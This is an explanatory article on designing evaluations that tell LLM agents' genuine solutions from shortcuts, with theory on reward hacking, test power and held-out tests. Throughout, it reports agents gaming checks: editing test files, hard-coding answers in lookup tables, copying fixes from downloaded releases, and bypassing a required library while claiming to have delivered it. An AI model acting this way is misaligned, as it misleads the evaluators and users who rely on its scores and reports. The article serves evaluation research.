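# Designing evaluations of LLM agents that tell general solutions from shortcuts

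## What an agent evaluation measures, and how a shortcut can pass it

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) together with code that lets it read files, run commands and edit programs in steps, looking at each result before continuing. An agent evaluation gives the agent a task, lets it work without help and then checks what it has produced. Developers, buyers and public institutes treat the scores as evidence of ability when they track how capable models are becoming and decide where to use them.

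An agent can pass an evaluation without solving the task. It may have seen the answer in its training data, or found a way to satisfy the check without doing the work. Either way, it gets the same score as an agent that solved the task. Telling these cases apart starts with examining the parts of an evaluation, since most of them can let an agent pass by a shortcut.

### The parts of an evaluation

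Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. According to *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026), a study of command-line tasks, the parts of an agent task include a written instruction, files, software dependencies, tools, the environment in which commands run, a verifier and a reference solution. The reference solution is a known correct answer, which proves that the task is solvable and that correct work passes.

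The model in an agent only takes in text and returns text. The harness, the non-learned code around the model, carries out the actions the model requests. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes this as a short loop. The harness starts a history containing only the task and sends it to the model with a list of tools. If the reply contains a tool call, such as a command that prints a file, the harness executes the call, adds the output to the history and queries the model again. The run ends when a reply contains no tool call. The trajectory is the full record of the run's messages, tool calls, outputs and edits.

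An agent evaluation measures the outcome of the agent's work, not what the agent reports in its closing message. In Anthropic's example, an agent may say that it has booked a flight, but what counts is whether the reservation exists in the database. Evaluators inspect the finished work in a grading environment, which the agent should not be able to access. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has seen agents try to interfere with grading. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI’s agent evaluations* describes models that edited the test files of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 past issues from open-source Python projects. The edits did not affect the scores, because the scoring system restored the original files before grading.

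The checker is the procedure that decides whether a task counts as solved. It is deterministic if it always gives the same verdict on the same work. A well-built test program is deterministic, but a second language model judging the work generally is not. The agent can read or run visible tests while it works, but it never sees held-out tests. SWE-bench Verified uses only held-out tests. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each problem comes with tests that fail on the unrepaired code and pass after a correct fix, plus regression tests that pass both before and after. A problem counts as solved only if every test passes.

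Each run yields a 1 or a 0, and the score is an average over tasks and runs. The choice of average matters because the same agent can pass a task today and fail it tomorrow. *When Agents Fail* (2026), a study of whether the model or the harness causes failures, reports two figures from four attempts per task. Mean-of-4 is the success rate of a run picked at random, while Best-of-4 is the share of tasks that the agent solved at least once. An agent that passes a task in three of four runs gets 0.75 on Mean-of-4 and 1 on Best-of-4 for that task. The chance that every run succeeds is usually lower than either figure. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% success rate per run will succeed in three out of three runs only about 42% of the time.

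When a task has several checks, the evaluator can require all of them to pass, set a threshold for their weighted sum, or combine the two methods. A gate is a condition that must hold before any other part of the score counts. Some checks apply to the trajectory rather than the finished work. *When Agents Fail* separates the two. A run that gets a correct result but later exits abnormally still counts as a success on the task, but not as a clean run. Trajectory health is the general term for how soundly a run proceeded, judged from its recorded steps, regardless of whether it passed.

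### One task and three submissions

In an invented example, an agent must fix a bug in a small open-source program that writes invoices. Each line of an invoice has an amount and a currency, and the invoice has a billing currency and a list of exchange rates. The program adds the amounts as if they were all in one currency. The agent receives the repository from before the fix, with an instruction to make the total correct for every invoice. To do this, the program must convert each line into the billing currency at the invoice's own rates, add the results, and round once, at the end, to that currency's smallest unit.

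There are three visible tests.

| Invoice | Lines | Rate | Total from the broken program | Correct total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, billed in euros | 100.00 EUR and 50.00 USD | 1 USD = 0.90 EUR | 150.00 | 145.00 |
| B, billed in dollars | 20.00 USD and 1,000 JPY | 1 JPY = 0.007 USD | 1,020.00 | 27.00 |
| C, billed in pounds | 12.50 GBP and 7.50 GBP | none needed | 20.00 | 20.00 |

Invoices A and B fail until the agent does something about the bug. Invoice C is a regression test.

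One agent opens the test file and writes a program that recognises invoices A and B by their numbers, returns 145.00 and 27.00 from a lookup table, and totals every other invoice with the old code. Another agent writes out the maintainers' patch from memory, including the variable names, without looking for the bug. The maintainers had fixed it a year ago, and the public repository was in the model's training data. The last agent traces the wrong total to the loop that sums the amounts, adds the conversion, moves the rounding to the end, and tests the result on its own invoice in Swiss francs.

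All of them pass three tests out of three.

Both of the odd submissions are plausible. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to build whole programs, and one submitted a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a hash table of memorised test inputs. In an example of recall, OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 a fragment of one SWE-bench Verified issue, and the model returned the file, the method and the new condition from the original human fix.

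The careful repair is a generalising solution, meaning that it meets the specification on inputs and in situations the agent has never seen. The patch from memory is a memorised solution, meaning an answer reproduced from training data, whether or not it is correct. The patch is correct here, but it would have been wrong if the evaluator had changed the rounding rule.

The lookup table is a shortcut, a way to pass the checker either without meeting the specification or by obtaining the answer instead of working it out. An agent takes the second kind of shortcut if it downloads the current release of the invoicing program and copies the repaired function. CAISI caught OpenAI's o3 model using this method on SWE-bench Verified. The copied code could be identical to the memorised patch, and only the trajectory would show that one agent downloaded the code and the other remembered it. *Shortcutting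 the Fix* (2026), a study of such exploits in software benchmarks, uses a similar definition, in which a shortcut satisfies the verification criteria without independently completing the task as intended.

Two related sets of terms are often used. Reward hacking means scoring high on a measure without achieving what the measure is meant to capture. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where the measure is the reward used to train the model, and it overlaps heavily with specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Because its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, the arm flipped the block over. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, CAISI's account of its own findings, classify cheating by how it works. Grader gaming exploits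 a gap in the scoring, as the lookup table does. In solution contamination, the agent accesses information during the run that improperly reveals the answer, as with the downloaded release.

### Where the borders are disputed

Researchers disagree about whether an agent that recalls a solution from training has taken a shortcut. Gui counts recall as honest work because the knowledge is already in the model when the run begins. OpenAI calls it contamination, compares it to students seeing the exam beforehand, and has stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores partly for this reason. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) lean toward OpenAI's view. They audited a run in which the agent received full marks for submitting a published sorting network (a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts a list in order), and they classed the score as misleading because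 the agent's trajectory contained no search for one.

Much of this disagreement goes away once the evaluator writes down what claim the result should support. A remembered patch is as good as any other for an owner who wants the invoicing program repaired, but it is very little evidence for a bank that wants to know whether the agent could repair private accounting code. People mostly read benchmark scores as the bank would, so treating recall as contamination looks like the safer default.

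What counts as a shortcut also depends on the evaluation's purpose. An agent can take one without breaking a stated rule. Shao and colleagues point out that ordinary searching or caching can comply with every rule and still spoil the measurement. Under NIST's *Background* to the CAISI findings, the evaluator's intent is decisive, regardless of whether the model understood it or should have. This standard is workable, but evaluators have to record their intent, or it can't be used to classify a solution later. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from the flipped block to AlphaGo's Move 37, a surprising and excellent play, and concede that they have no objective way to distinguish the two kinds.

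The other dispute concerns failure on unseen cases. Suppose a fourth agent writes a program that converts every line correctly but rounds each one before adding. It passes A, B and C. On a held-out invoice billed in euros, with three lines of 1.04 dollars and a rate of 0.90, it returns 2.82 instead of the correct 2.81. The agent misread or forgot a sentence of the instruction, but it didn't cheat. The lookup table fails the same test because it falls back on the old addition, which skips the conversion and returns 3.12.

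Zhao and colleagues interpret any such gap between visible and held-out results as reward hacking. They argue that their held-out tests add no requirements to the specification, so a compliant program would pass both sets. A gap therefore shows that the program is not compliant, but not why. Some of the failures they describe, such as features that work individually but do not share state, could just as well result from weak engineering.

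*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a benchmark that makes cheating easy on purpose, separates honest failures from cheating more carefully. It has a category for legitimate but incorrect work, and the paper reports honest attempts that failed a held-out test because they missed an edge case or ran too slowly. Between this category and hard-coding, it places heuristic solutions, such as a program that solves small inputs properly but returns a fixed value for all large ones. The paper classes these as misaligned behaviour but not as blatant reward hacking, and it allows that some people might prefer such a "best effort" to nothing. These distinctions hardly matter for a correctness score, but they matter a great deal for reporting how often an agent cheats.

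### Two conditions for a valid score

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, the paper that introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, reduce the requirements to two. Task validity holds when an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability in question. Outcome validity holds when a positive verdict truly indicates that the agent did the task. Together they form a chain:

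ability ⇔ task done ⇔ pass

An agent with the ability being tested would still fail the task if the repository lacked the exchange rates, and an agent without that ability could complete it by copying the maintainers' patch from a forgotten folder. The checker can also make mistakes, either by passing wrong work (a false accept) or by failing correct work (a false reject). OpenAI found false rejects in a SWE-bench Verified problem whose tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The problem description never mentions that name, so many valid fixes crash on import.

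The lookup table breaks the right-hand link, because the program passes the tests but the invoices are still wrong. The remembered patch leaves that link intact because it does repair the program, so no improvement to the tests will catch it. It breaks the left-hand link if the evaluation is meant to measure the ability to repair unfamiliar code. An evaluator who considers only the quality of the tests will therefore miss failures of the left-hand link.

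Later work has built on these two conditions. *SciVisAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that analyse and visualise scientific data, uses them to argue for its own soundness. Shao and colleagues extend the "only if" half of task validity to everything an agent can observe or influence during a run, including feedback from the scorer. They require that the ability be necessary for success along every such path. Both conditions are ideals. Zhu and colleagues expect some benchmarks to fall short of them, and their checklist includes guidance on reporting the shortfall.

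### Evidence that can separate the submissions

Before any run, the evaluator can work out which invoices could separate the programs. An invoice entirely in pounds cannot, since even the old addition gets it right. Held-out tests, such as the invoice with three lines of 1.04 dollars, expose the lookup table but not the remembered patch. A task variant, a changed version that a general method solves as easily as the original, can expose the patch too. If the rates now give dollars per euro instead of euros per dollar, code from memory multiplies where it should divide. An impossible task has tests that contradict its specification, such as a visible test that requires 150.00 for invoice A. An agent can pass only by violating the specification, so *Truthgate* (2026), a study of coding agents on such tasks, describes any pass as a cheat by construction. To audit the checker, the evaluator submits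 the reference solution along with seeded wrong solutions, which are deliberately bad work such as an empty patch or the lookup table, and counts the false rejects and false accepts. The trajectory can show whether the agent copied totals out of the test file, wrote a finished patch without opening the source code, or traced the error to the loop that caused it.

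## Theory: why no finite checker settles the matter, and what makes a test case informative

A test suite is a finite list of inputs, each with the output a program should return. Anyone can write a program that is right on the listed inputs and wrong elsewhere, such as the lookup table for invoices A and B. Passing a suite of any length therefore never proves that a program meets its specification, though failing a single correct test proves that it doesn't.

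Reading the code does not remove this limit. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has a particular property of behaviour, unless all programs have that property or none do. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) uses the theorem to prove that no algorithm can reliably certify agents as generally intelligent from their descriptions. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) shows that running a program for long enough will reveal a forbidden operation if it ever performs one, but no system of checkable evidence can clear every program that never does. One of the paper's example programs checks the even numbers above 2 and performs the forbidden operation only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved or disproved.

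Programs like this are rare. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and concluded that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". A reviewer can usually tell a lookup table from code that computes a currency conversion. But agents' submissions aren't random programs, because developers train agents to pass tests and select the ones that do.

### Goodhart's law applied to tests

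The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. In Strathern's more familiar version, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies this to benchmarks, arguing that a score is informative only while it correlates with the ability behind it, and that training on public test items, selective reporting and tuning all weaken the correlation.

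How much damage this does depends on the errors in the score. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy. If the discrepancies follow a normal distribution, selecting for high M does only mild harm. If very large discrepancies are common enough (a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), M and G are negatively correlated among the top values of M. Test scores have a ceiling, so this result applies to them only loosely. Still, a test suite that slightly overrates every submission is a smaller problem than one that gives full marks to a few submissions with no merit.

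Even an honest agent can pass a test with a wrong solution if it keeps retrying. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied systems that generate new solutions until one passes the unit tests. Resampling does not lower the probability of a false accept, so that probability limits the accuracy such a system can reach, whatever its computing budget. When they included a penalty for false accepts, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

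### When a score can rank agents wrongly

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave reward hacking its first formal definition. They work in reinforcement learning, where a policy gives the probability of each action in each state and a reward function scores those actions. The value J(π) of a policy π is the total reward it can expect, usually with later rewards discounted. Let J₁ be the value under the true reward and J₂ the value under a proxy. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

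J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If no such pair exists, they are unhackable, and raising the proxy can never lower the true value. Ties do not count as hacking.

In the paper's example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important, but its owner rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans each room or doesn't, this proxy is unhackable, because a plan with a higher proxy score never cleans fewer rooms. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning only the other two rooms scores 0, although the second plan cleans more rooms.

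Even the good proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act randomly. A robot that cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and does nothing else has an expected score of 0.6 on both measures, while one that cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it gives every policy the same value or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. The same holds for any set that includes a policy together with all small variations on it, so considering only policies that score well on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, does not help.

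The proof is short for policies that can depend on their whole history. If the two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. An agent can follow the best one with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. Any other policy π has the same true value as the mixture with λ = α and the same proxy value as the mixture with λ = β. If α and β differed, the mixture with λ halfway between them would score higher than π on one reward and lower on the other, so the rewards would be hackable. Therefore α equals β for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies the same way. Policies that depend only on the current state need a longer argument, based on how often each policy takes each action.

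If the set of policies is finite, however, Skalse and colleagues show that some unhackable proxy always exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds to their theorem the missing condition that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) must not all lie on one line.

For a test suite, the proxy is the share of visible tests passed, and the true reward is the share of all possible invoices totalled correctly. The lookup table and the careful repair tie at three out of three, which the definition allows. The suite is still hackable, because a program that converts every currency except yen fails invoice B and scores below the lookup table, even though it may be right on far more invoices. The theorem implies that any imperfect suite will misrank some pair of possible agents, unless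 it gives all of them the same score. In the finite case, an evaluator with a list of known submissions, including seeded wrong solutions, can check directly whether the suite ranks them properly, but nobody can list everything an LLM agent might submit.

The theorem does not establish how large the misranking is or whether any agent will exploit it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built imperfect rewards by hand and saw hacking in five of nine settings. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that we cannot infer from hackability whether the resulting policy does good or harm. A less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), starts from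 a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a reference policy. The proxy is hackable if optimising it yields less true reward than the reference policy does. This definition is closer to what an evaluator wants to know, and an experiment can test whether a proxy meets it.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, predict that an optimised agent will put too little effort into the dimensions of quality that an evaluation doesn't measure. They assume that work has more such dimensions than the evaluation measures, that effort is limited, and that agents respond to what is measured. They also argue that tools make the problem worse because tools interact in pairs. If every pair matters, 10 tools create at least 55 dimensions to check and 20 tools create at least 210, so an evaluator who adds checks in proportion to the number of tools falls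 behind. This second result depends on a fixed fraction of tool pairs mattering however many tools there are, which seems doubtful for agents whose tools mostly do separate jobs.

### How many unseen checks it takes

Suppose nine in ten of a company's invoices are in a single currency. The old addition is correct for those, so the lookup table is right on a fraction q = 0.9 of inputs. If the evaluator draws n unseen invoices independently and at random, the program passes all of them with probability qⁿ. To get this below 1%, n must exceed ln(0.01) / ln(q), which is 43.7 here, so the evaluator needs 44 invoices. The required number rises steeply as q approaches 1.

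| Share of inputs the shortcut gets right | Independent checks needed to bring its chance of passing below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 |
| 0.7 | 13 |
| 0.9 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 4,603 |

This is elementary probability, not an experimental finding, and it applies only to one shortcut submitted once. If an agent submits a hundred different shortcuts, each with an independent 1% chance of passing, at least one will pass about 63% of the time.

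*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers a model that misbehaves only in a fraction ε of situations, when the evaluator cannot tell from outside which situations these are. If the evaluator runs m tests and m × ε is about 1 or less, testing cannot settle whether the model is safe, even if the evaluator chooses each question based on earlier answers. For example, if a model fails in one out of 10,000 situations, an evaluator who runs 1,000 random tests would see no failures about 90% of the time.

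### Why real checks do worse than the formula

The formula is exact for a fixed program and independently drawn inputs, but few test suites are built that way. Test authors vary cases they already have, so all the cases can miss the same problem. Failures also cluster. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes how a program's inputs can move into a region where it fails and stay there for a while, so that one failure makes the next more likely. By the same logic, an evaluator learns little more from ten invoices in the region where the lookup table works than from one.

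Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, estimate the loss with a formula from survey sampling. If the average correlation between tests is ρ, then n tests are equivalent to about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, the 44 checks are equivalent to about 8, and the lookup table's chance of passing rises from 1% to about 42%. Adding more tests of the same kind hardly helps, because they can never be equivalent to more than 1/ρ, or 10, independent checks, and the lookup table would still pass those 35% of the time. The formula is an approximation, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, and ρ is hard to know in advance.

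There can be a limit to how many shortcuts extra checks eliminate. Suppose half the shortcuts are right on 80% of inputs, and the other half are right on every kind of input the test author thought of. Their average accuracy on the checks is still 90%. Forty-four checks eliminate nearly all of the first half, but even 44,000 would eliminate none of the second.

The remedy is to choose test cases that target the suspected shortcut. A random invoice exposes the lookup table one time in ten, but a new invoice with two currencies exposes it every time, so this one case is more likely to expose it than all 44 random ones. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017), a textbook on concurrent software, makes the same calculation for intermittent bugs. A targeted test that raises the failure rate from 1% to 30% cuts the number of runs needed for 99% confidence from 458 to 13.

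Ma and colleagues tested the idea on contest programming problems, with an average of about 37 wrong human submissions per problem. Their method gives a language model correct solutions, along with failed attempts paired with their corrected versions, and asks it to find inputs on which the failed and corrected programs give different outputs. On problems from one contest site, 50 of these tests detected 93.81% of wrong submissions, while 100 random tests detected 82.85%. The 50 tests rejected every known wrong submission on 41.33% of the problems, compared with 21.89% for the random tests, so at least one wrong program still passed on more than half of the problems. A gain of this size may not carry over to agents' shortcuts, because the wrong submissions were human mistakes.

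### The discriminating power of a case

The discriminating power of a test case is the probability that a general solution passes it minus the probability that a shortcut passes it:

power = P(pass given a general solution) − P(pass given a shortcut)

It ranges from −1 to 1 and depends on the shortcut. Here are four possible cases for the invoicing task, counting the remembered patch as a shortcut too.

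| Case | Power against the lookup table | Power against the remembered patch |
|---|---|---|
| A new invoice entirely in pounds | 0 | 0 |
| Three lines of 1.04 dollars, billed in euros | 1 | 0 |
| A new invoice with the rates stated the other way round | 1 | 1 |
| A test that imports a function name found only in the maintainers' patch | about 0 | about −1 |

The last case is worse than useless because almost every honest repair fails it, while an agent that remembers the original patch passes. This happens in the SWE-bench Verified problem with `get_annotation`. The low pass rate may lead an evaluator to mistake such a case for a demanding one, but difficulty alone doesn't show that a case can tell general solutions from shortcuts.

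Bayes' rule turns these probabilities into what a pass is worth. Suppose that 30% of submissions are shortcuts and that general solutions pass 95% of the time. If shortcuts pass with probability s, then

P(general given a pass) = (0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × s).

| Shortcuts that pass | Power | Overall pass rate | P(general given a pass) | P(general given a fail) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.05 | 93.5% | 0.71 | 0.54 |
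| 20% | 0.75 | 72.5% | 0.92 | 0.13 |

The inputs are invented. With the weak test, a pass barely raises the evaluator's probability that a solution is general above the initial 0.70, and more than half of the failures are general solutions. The weak test's score of 93.5% looks much better than the 72.5% in the other row, but the agents did the same work in both.

A pass on a low-power case can still be strong evidence, because its value depends on the ratio of the two probabilities. For example, a very hard case that 10% of general solutions and 1% of shortcuts pass has a power of only 0.09, but a pass would raise the probability of a general solution to 0.96. Since the evaluator would rarely see a pass, a suite can include such cases but cannot rely mainly on them.

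### Which shortcuts agents take

These calculations all require values for the share of shortcuts, the fraction of inputs they get right and how often they pass. Theory gives some guidance on where to look for shortcuts. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts reward hacking into two overlapping kinds: the reward itself is flawed, or the environment has a gap, such as a bug, that lets the agent bypass the challenge. The first calls for a better checker and the second for a better-sealed environment.

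But identifying a category of shortcut does not predict which shortcuts agents will take. After watching the robot arm flip the red block, Krakovna and colleagues could say that the reward should also have required the block's top face to be above its bottom face and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. They add that it is easy to miss one of these criteria when writing the specification. Similarly, a test case aimed at lookup tables is worth writing only if agents submit them, and finding that out takes experiments with real agents.

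## Experiments with visible and held-out tests

Evaluators often test whether agents take shortcuts by giving an agent one specification and comparing its results on visible and held-out tests. They run the held-out tests only after the agent has finished.

SpecBench, the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, makes this comparison. Each task starts with a written specification and a skeleton program whose functions are still empty. The agent writes code, runs the visible tests and revises, for a fixed number of steps. In the task of building an SQL database, each visible test checks one feature, such as joining two tables or grouping rows. A held-out test combines several features in a single query, which the specification also requires. A reference solution passes every test in both sets, so the two sets do not contradict each other. The gap is the difference between the two pass rates:

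gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

A program that passes 98% of the visible tests and 60% of the held-out tests has a gap of 38 points.

### How large the gap gets

SpecBench has 30 tasks, from a JSON parser with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel with about 110,000. The average task has 59 visible and 93 held-out tests. Zhao and colleagues made about 2,000 runs, pairing several models with the harnesses Codex (from OpenAI), Claude Code (from Anthropic) and the open-source OpenCode. Almost every combination of model and harness averaged close to full marks on the visible tests. Held-out scores varied widely, and models that did worse on a general knowledge test also did worse on the held-out tests.

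Zhao and colleagues found that the gap grew with the size of the task. Its 90th percentile, the value that only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points (28 in the abstract) for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. Size is only a rough predictor, accounting for about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Having fewer visible tests per line of code may explain part of the trend. The short tasks average 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines of reference code and the long ones 54 for 45,600 lines, so the number of visible tests per thousand lines falls from about ten to about one.

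Giving the agents more steps did not close the gap. In SpecBench, a search program repeatedly prompts the agent for new versions and, in two of its three variants, uses the visible score to decide which version to keep or develop. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout, and for Codex and Claude Code it rose in the later steps. Search can also make the result worse. In one run, Codex wrote a genuine C compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out tests. Later, it compiled the visible test programs with GCC, a compiler already installed on the machine, and stored their outputs in the 2,900-line lookup table. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out tests, and the search program selected it over the real compiler.

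An earlier version of the study found a similar trend for GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a graphics chip. The agent sped up the kernel in isolation, but not the training of a whole model, on 26.4% of tasks after 10 steps and 57.8% after 100. Zhao and colleagues count all of these cases as reward hacking. That seems too strong, because a legitimate speedup to a kernel can have no measurable effect on training if training spends little time in that kernel.

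### How much of the gap is exploitation

The same objection applies to SpecBench, where weak engineering can also produce a gap. When visible scores are near 100%, the gap is roughly the failure rate on the held-out tests. A small gap can also be misleading, as some agents' C compilers had a gap of zero because they did not work at all.

Zhao and colleagues inspected some of the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, features worked separately but not together. One SQL database passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the held-out tests, partly because its grouping code could not find columns from a joined table. They attribute this to optimising for one feature at a time, not to a deliberate hack.

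Zhao and colleagues also showed the agents tests that combine features, while keeping the held-out tests the same. If the agents had only lacked feedback, the gap should have shrunk. On the SQL database it fell from 35 points to 9, but that task has only 11 held-out tests, so the drop amounts to about three tests. On the C compiler the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. They conclude that some of these combinations are hard to implement.

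The most informative SpecBench result comes from a compiler that nobody had optimised for the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 had written it under human supervision, using a different suite of more than 900 C programs. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out tests, a gap of 14.5 points. Almost all of its failures came from accepting invalid programs, such as one that calls a two-argument function with three arguments. The held-out set has 61 tests that use invalid programs, while the visible tests cover only features of valid ones. Zhao and colleagues blame the other suite, which doesn't test invalid programs either, and call the result reward hacking. But the compiler could not have exploited visible tests that played no part in its development. A simpler explanation is that the two sets cover different behaviour, so any program with a weakness that only the held-out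 tests cover will show a gap.

To separate exploitation from honest failure, an evaluator needs runs in which the agent had no tests to exploit. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) includes six such runs. The agents had to rebuild a data table, written for the web framework React, as a reusable library for another framework, Angular. They had no access to the suite of 222 tests that compares the new table's behaviour with the original's. They built real libraries, wrote a few tests of their own and declared the work complete, but 33 to 74 of the 222 tests failed. The shortfall was therefore 15 to 33 percentage points even without a visible suite to exploit. Some of it may come from the scoring, since the researchers had to write a small application around each library before they could test it.

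Some gap between visible and held-out scores is normal, so its size matters more than its presence. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts planted in them, reports that most runs did at least slightly worse on held-out data. The median gap was larger in runs that a language model had labeled as reward hacking. But that model had access to the held-out scores, so its labels don't independently confirm that a large gap indicates cheating.

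An evaluator can learn more by holding out two sets of tests. One is similar to the visible tests, ideally drawn at random from the same pool, and the other combines features. The gap then splits into two parts:

visible − combined = (visible − similar) + (similar − combined)

Suppose an agent passes 98% of the visible tests, 95% of the similar ones and 60% of the combined ones. Of the 38-point gap between the visible and combined tests, only 3 points come from fitting the particular tests the agent saw. The other 35 arise because its program can't handle combinations, which may be a matter of ability. For the lookup-table compiler, almost the whole gap would be between the visible and similar tests, because the table fails on any program it does not contain. Even that gap isn't always due to cheating, since an agent that honestly fixes every bug the visible tests reveal will usually still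 have a few bugs that those tests miss.

### Scoring work and counting cheats

In EvilGenie, Gabor and colleagues used similar held-out tests. They took 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems, and removed a random 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten. The remaining cases and the script that ran them stayed in the agent's folder, where the agent could read or edit them. Nobody told the agents about the removed cases. They then compared three ways of detecting reward hacking: the held-out tests, a check for edits to the test files, and language models acting as judges.

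They concluded that held-out tests added little. The results below, for Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 on the 145 problems with unambiguous specifications, show why. The counts are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Type of submission | Passed all tests | Passed only the visible tests | Failed a visible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate attempt | 61 | 2 | 49 |
| Hard-coded answers | 0 | 1 | 2 |
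| Heuristic solution | 3 | 3 | 24 |

The held-out tests are a poor way to count misbehaviour. They flag 6 submissions, 2 of which are honest, and miss 29 of the 33 that hard-code answers or rely on heuristics. Most of those 29 had already failed a visible test. In some cases the agent had hard-coded only a few of the answers, and it often went on to try a proper solution.

The same tests seem to work much better for scoring correctness. Seventy submissions pass the visible tests, and 9 of these are either incorrect or rely on a heuristic that is wrong for some inputs. Six of the 9 fail the held-out tests. The other 3 pass because the problem's visible and held-out tests rarely include the inputs on which the heuristic fails. More cases from the same pool would probably not have helped much.

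The other two methods had different weaknesses. On these problems, the edit check caught Gemini CLI deleting or changing the test script six times, but its solution was correct each time. GPT-5, the judge that Gabor and colleagues preferred, missed none of the known cases on the unambiguous problems and raised one false alarm. They later used it without held-out tests to evaluate newer models, but the evidence for this choice is thin. The judges' results rest on 12 confirmed cases, and the researchers only spot-checked submissions that no method had flagged. Contest solutions are also short, so they are easier to judge than a 50,000-line compiler.

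### Passing the tests without delivering the work

Some shortcuts leave no gap between scores on visible and held-out tests. In the other twelve runs of *Building to the Test*, the agents could run the 222 tests but could see only each test's name and whether it passed. Eleven runs scored 221 or 222. In the twelfth, the agent never ran the suite, and its library scored 161.

The tests run on a web page, so an agent that uses them has to build a demonstration application, which is supposed to call the library. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz checked whether the demonstration called the library for four features: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. In seven of the twelve runs, the demonstration had its own code for at least one of these features, while the library's version was unused or missing. One agent put everything into a 1,758-line demonstration file and delivered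 no library, although it described one in its closing message.

To confirm that code was unused, the researchers replaced parts of the libraries with code that does nothing. All 29 resizing tests still passed in a run with GPT-5.5, but 12 of the 29 failed in a run with Claude Opus 4.7 whose demonstration did call the library. Evaluators can use this method whenever a task requires a particular component and the tests exercise it only indirectly.

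GPT-5.5 bypassed its library in five of six runs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in two of six. In half of the runs, the instructions called the tests a development aid and not the goal. In those runs, Claude Opus 4.7 always used its library, but GPT-5.5 bypassed its own both times it used the tests. The experiment covers one task with three runs per model and condition, so it shows that the behaviour occurs but not how common it is.

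The researchers don't call this reward hacking, because the tests are accurate and the table does behave like the original. It is still a shortcut, because the specification asked for a reusable library. More tests of the demonstration would not have revealed the shortcut. A useful held-out test has to use the work as its user will, in this case by importing the library into a new application.

### Tests written in response to a submission

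A fixed held-out set covers only the failures its writers thought of. An old remedy is to add more tests. EvalPlus (2023) adds them to HumanEval, an early benchmark of short Python functions, and UTBoost (2025) generates them for SWE-bench. Both add the tests before examining any submissions.

In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) write new tests after seeing each submission that has passed. An auditing agent splits the task's instruction into separate requirements, looks for ones that the submission may violate and writes a test for each suspected violation. The test counts only if the reference solution passes it and the submission fails it. A second agent then rejects the test if it demands something the instruction does not.

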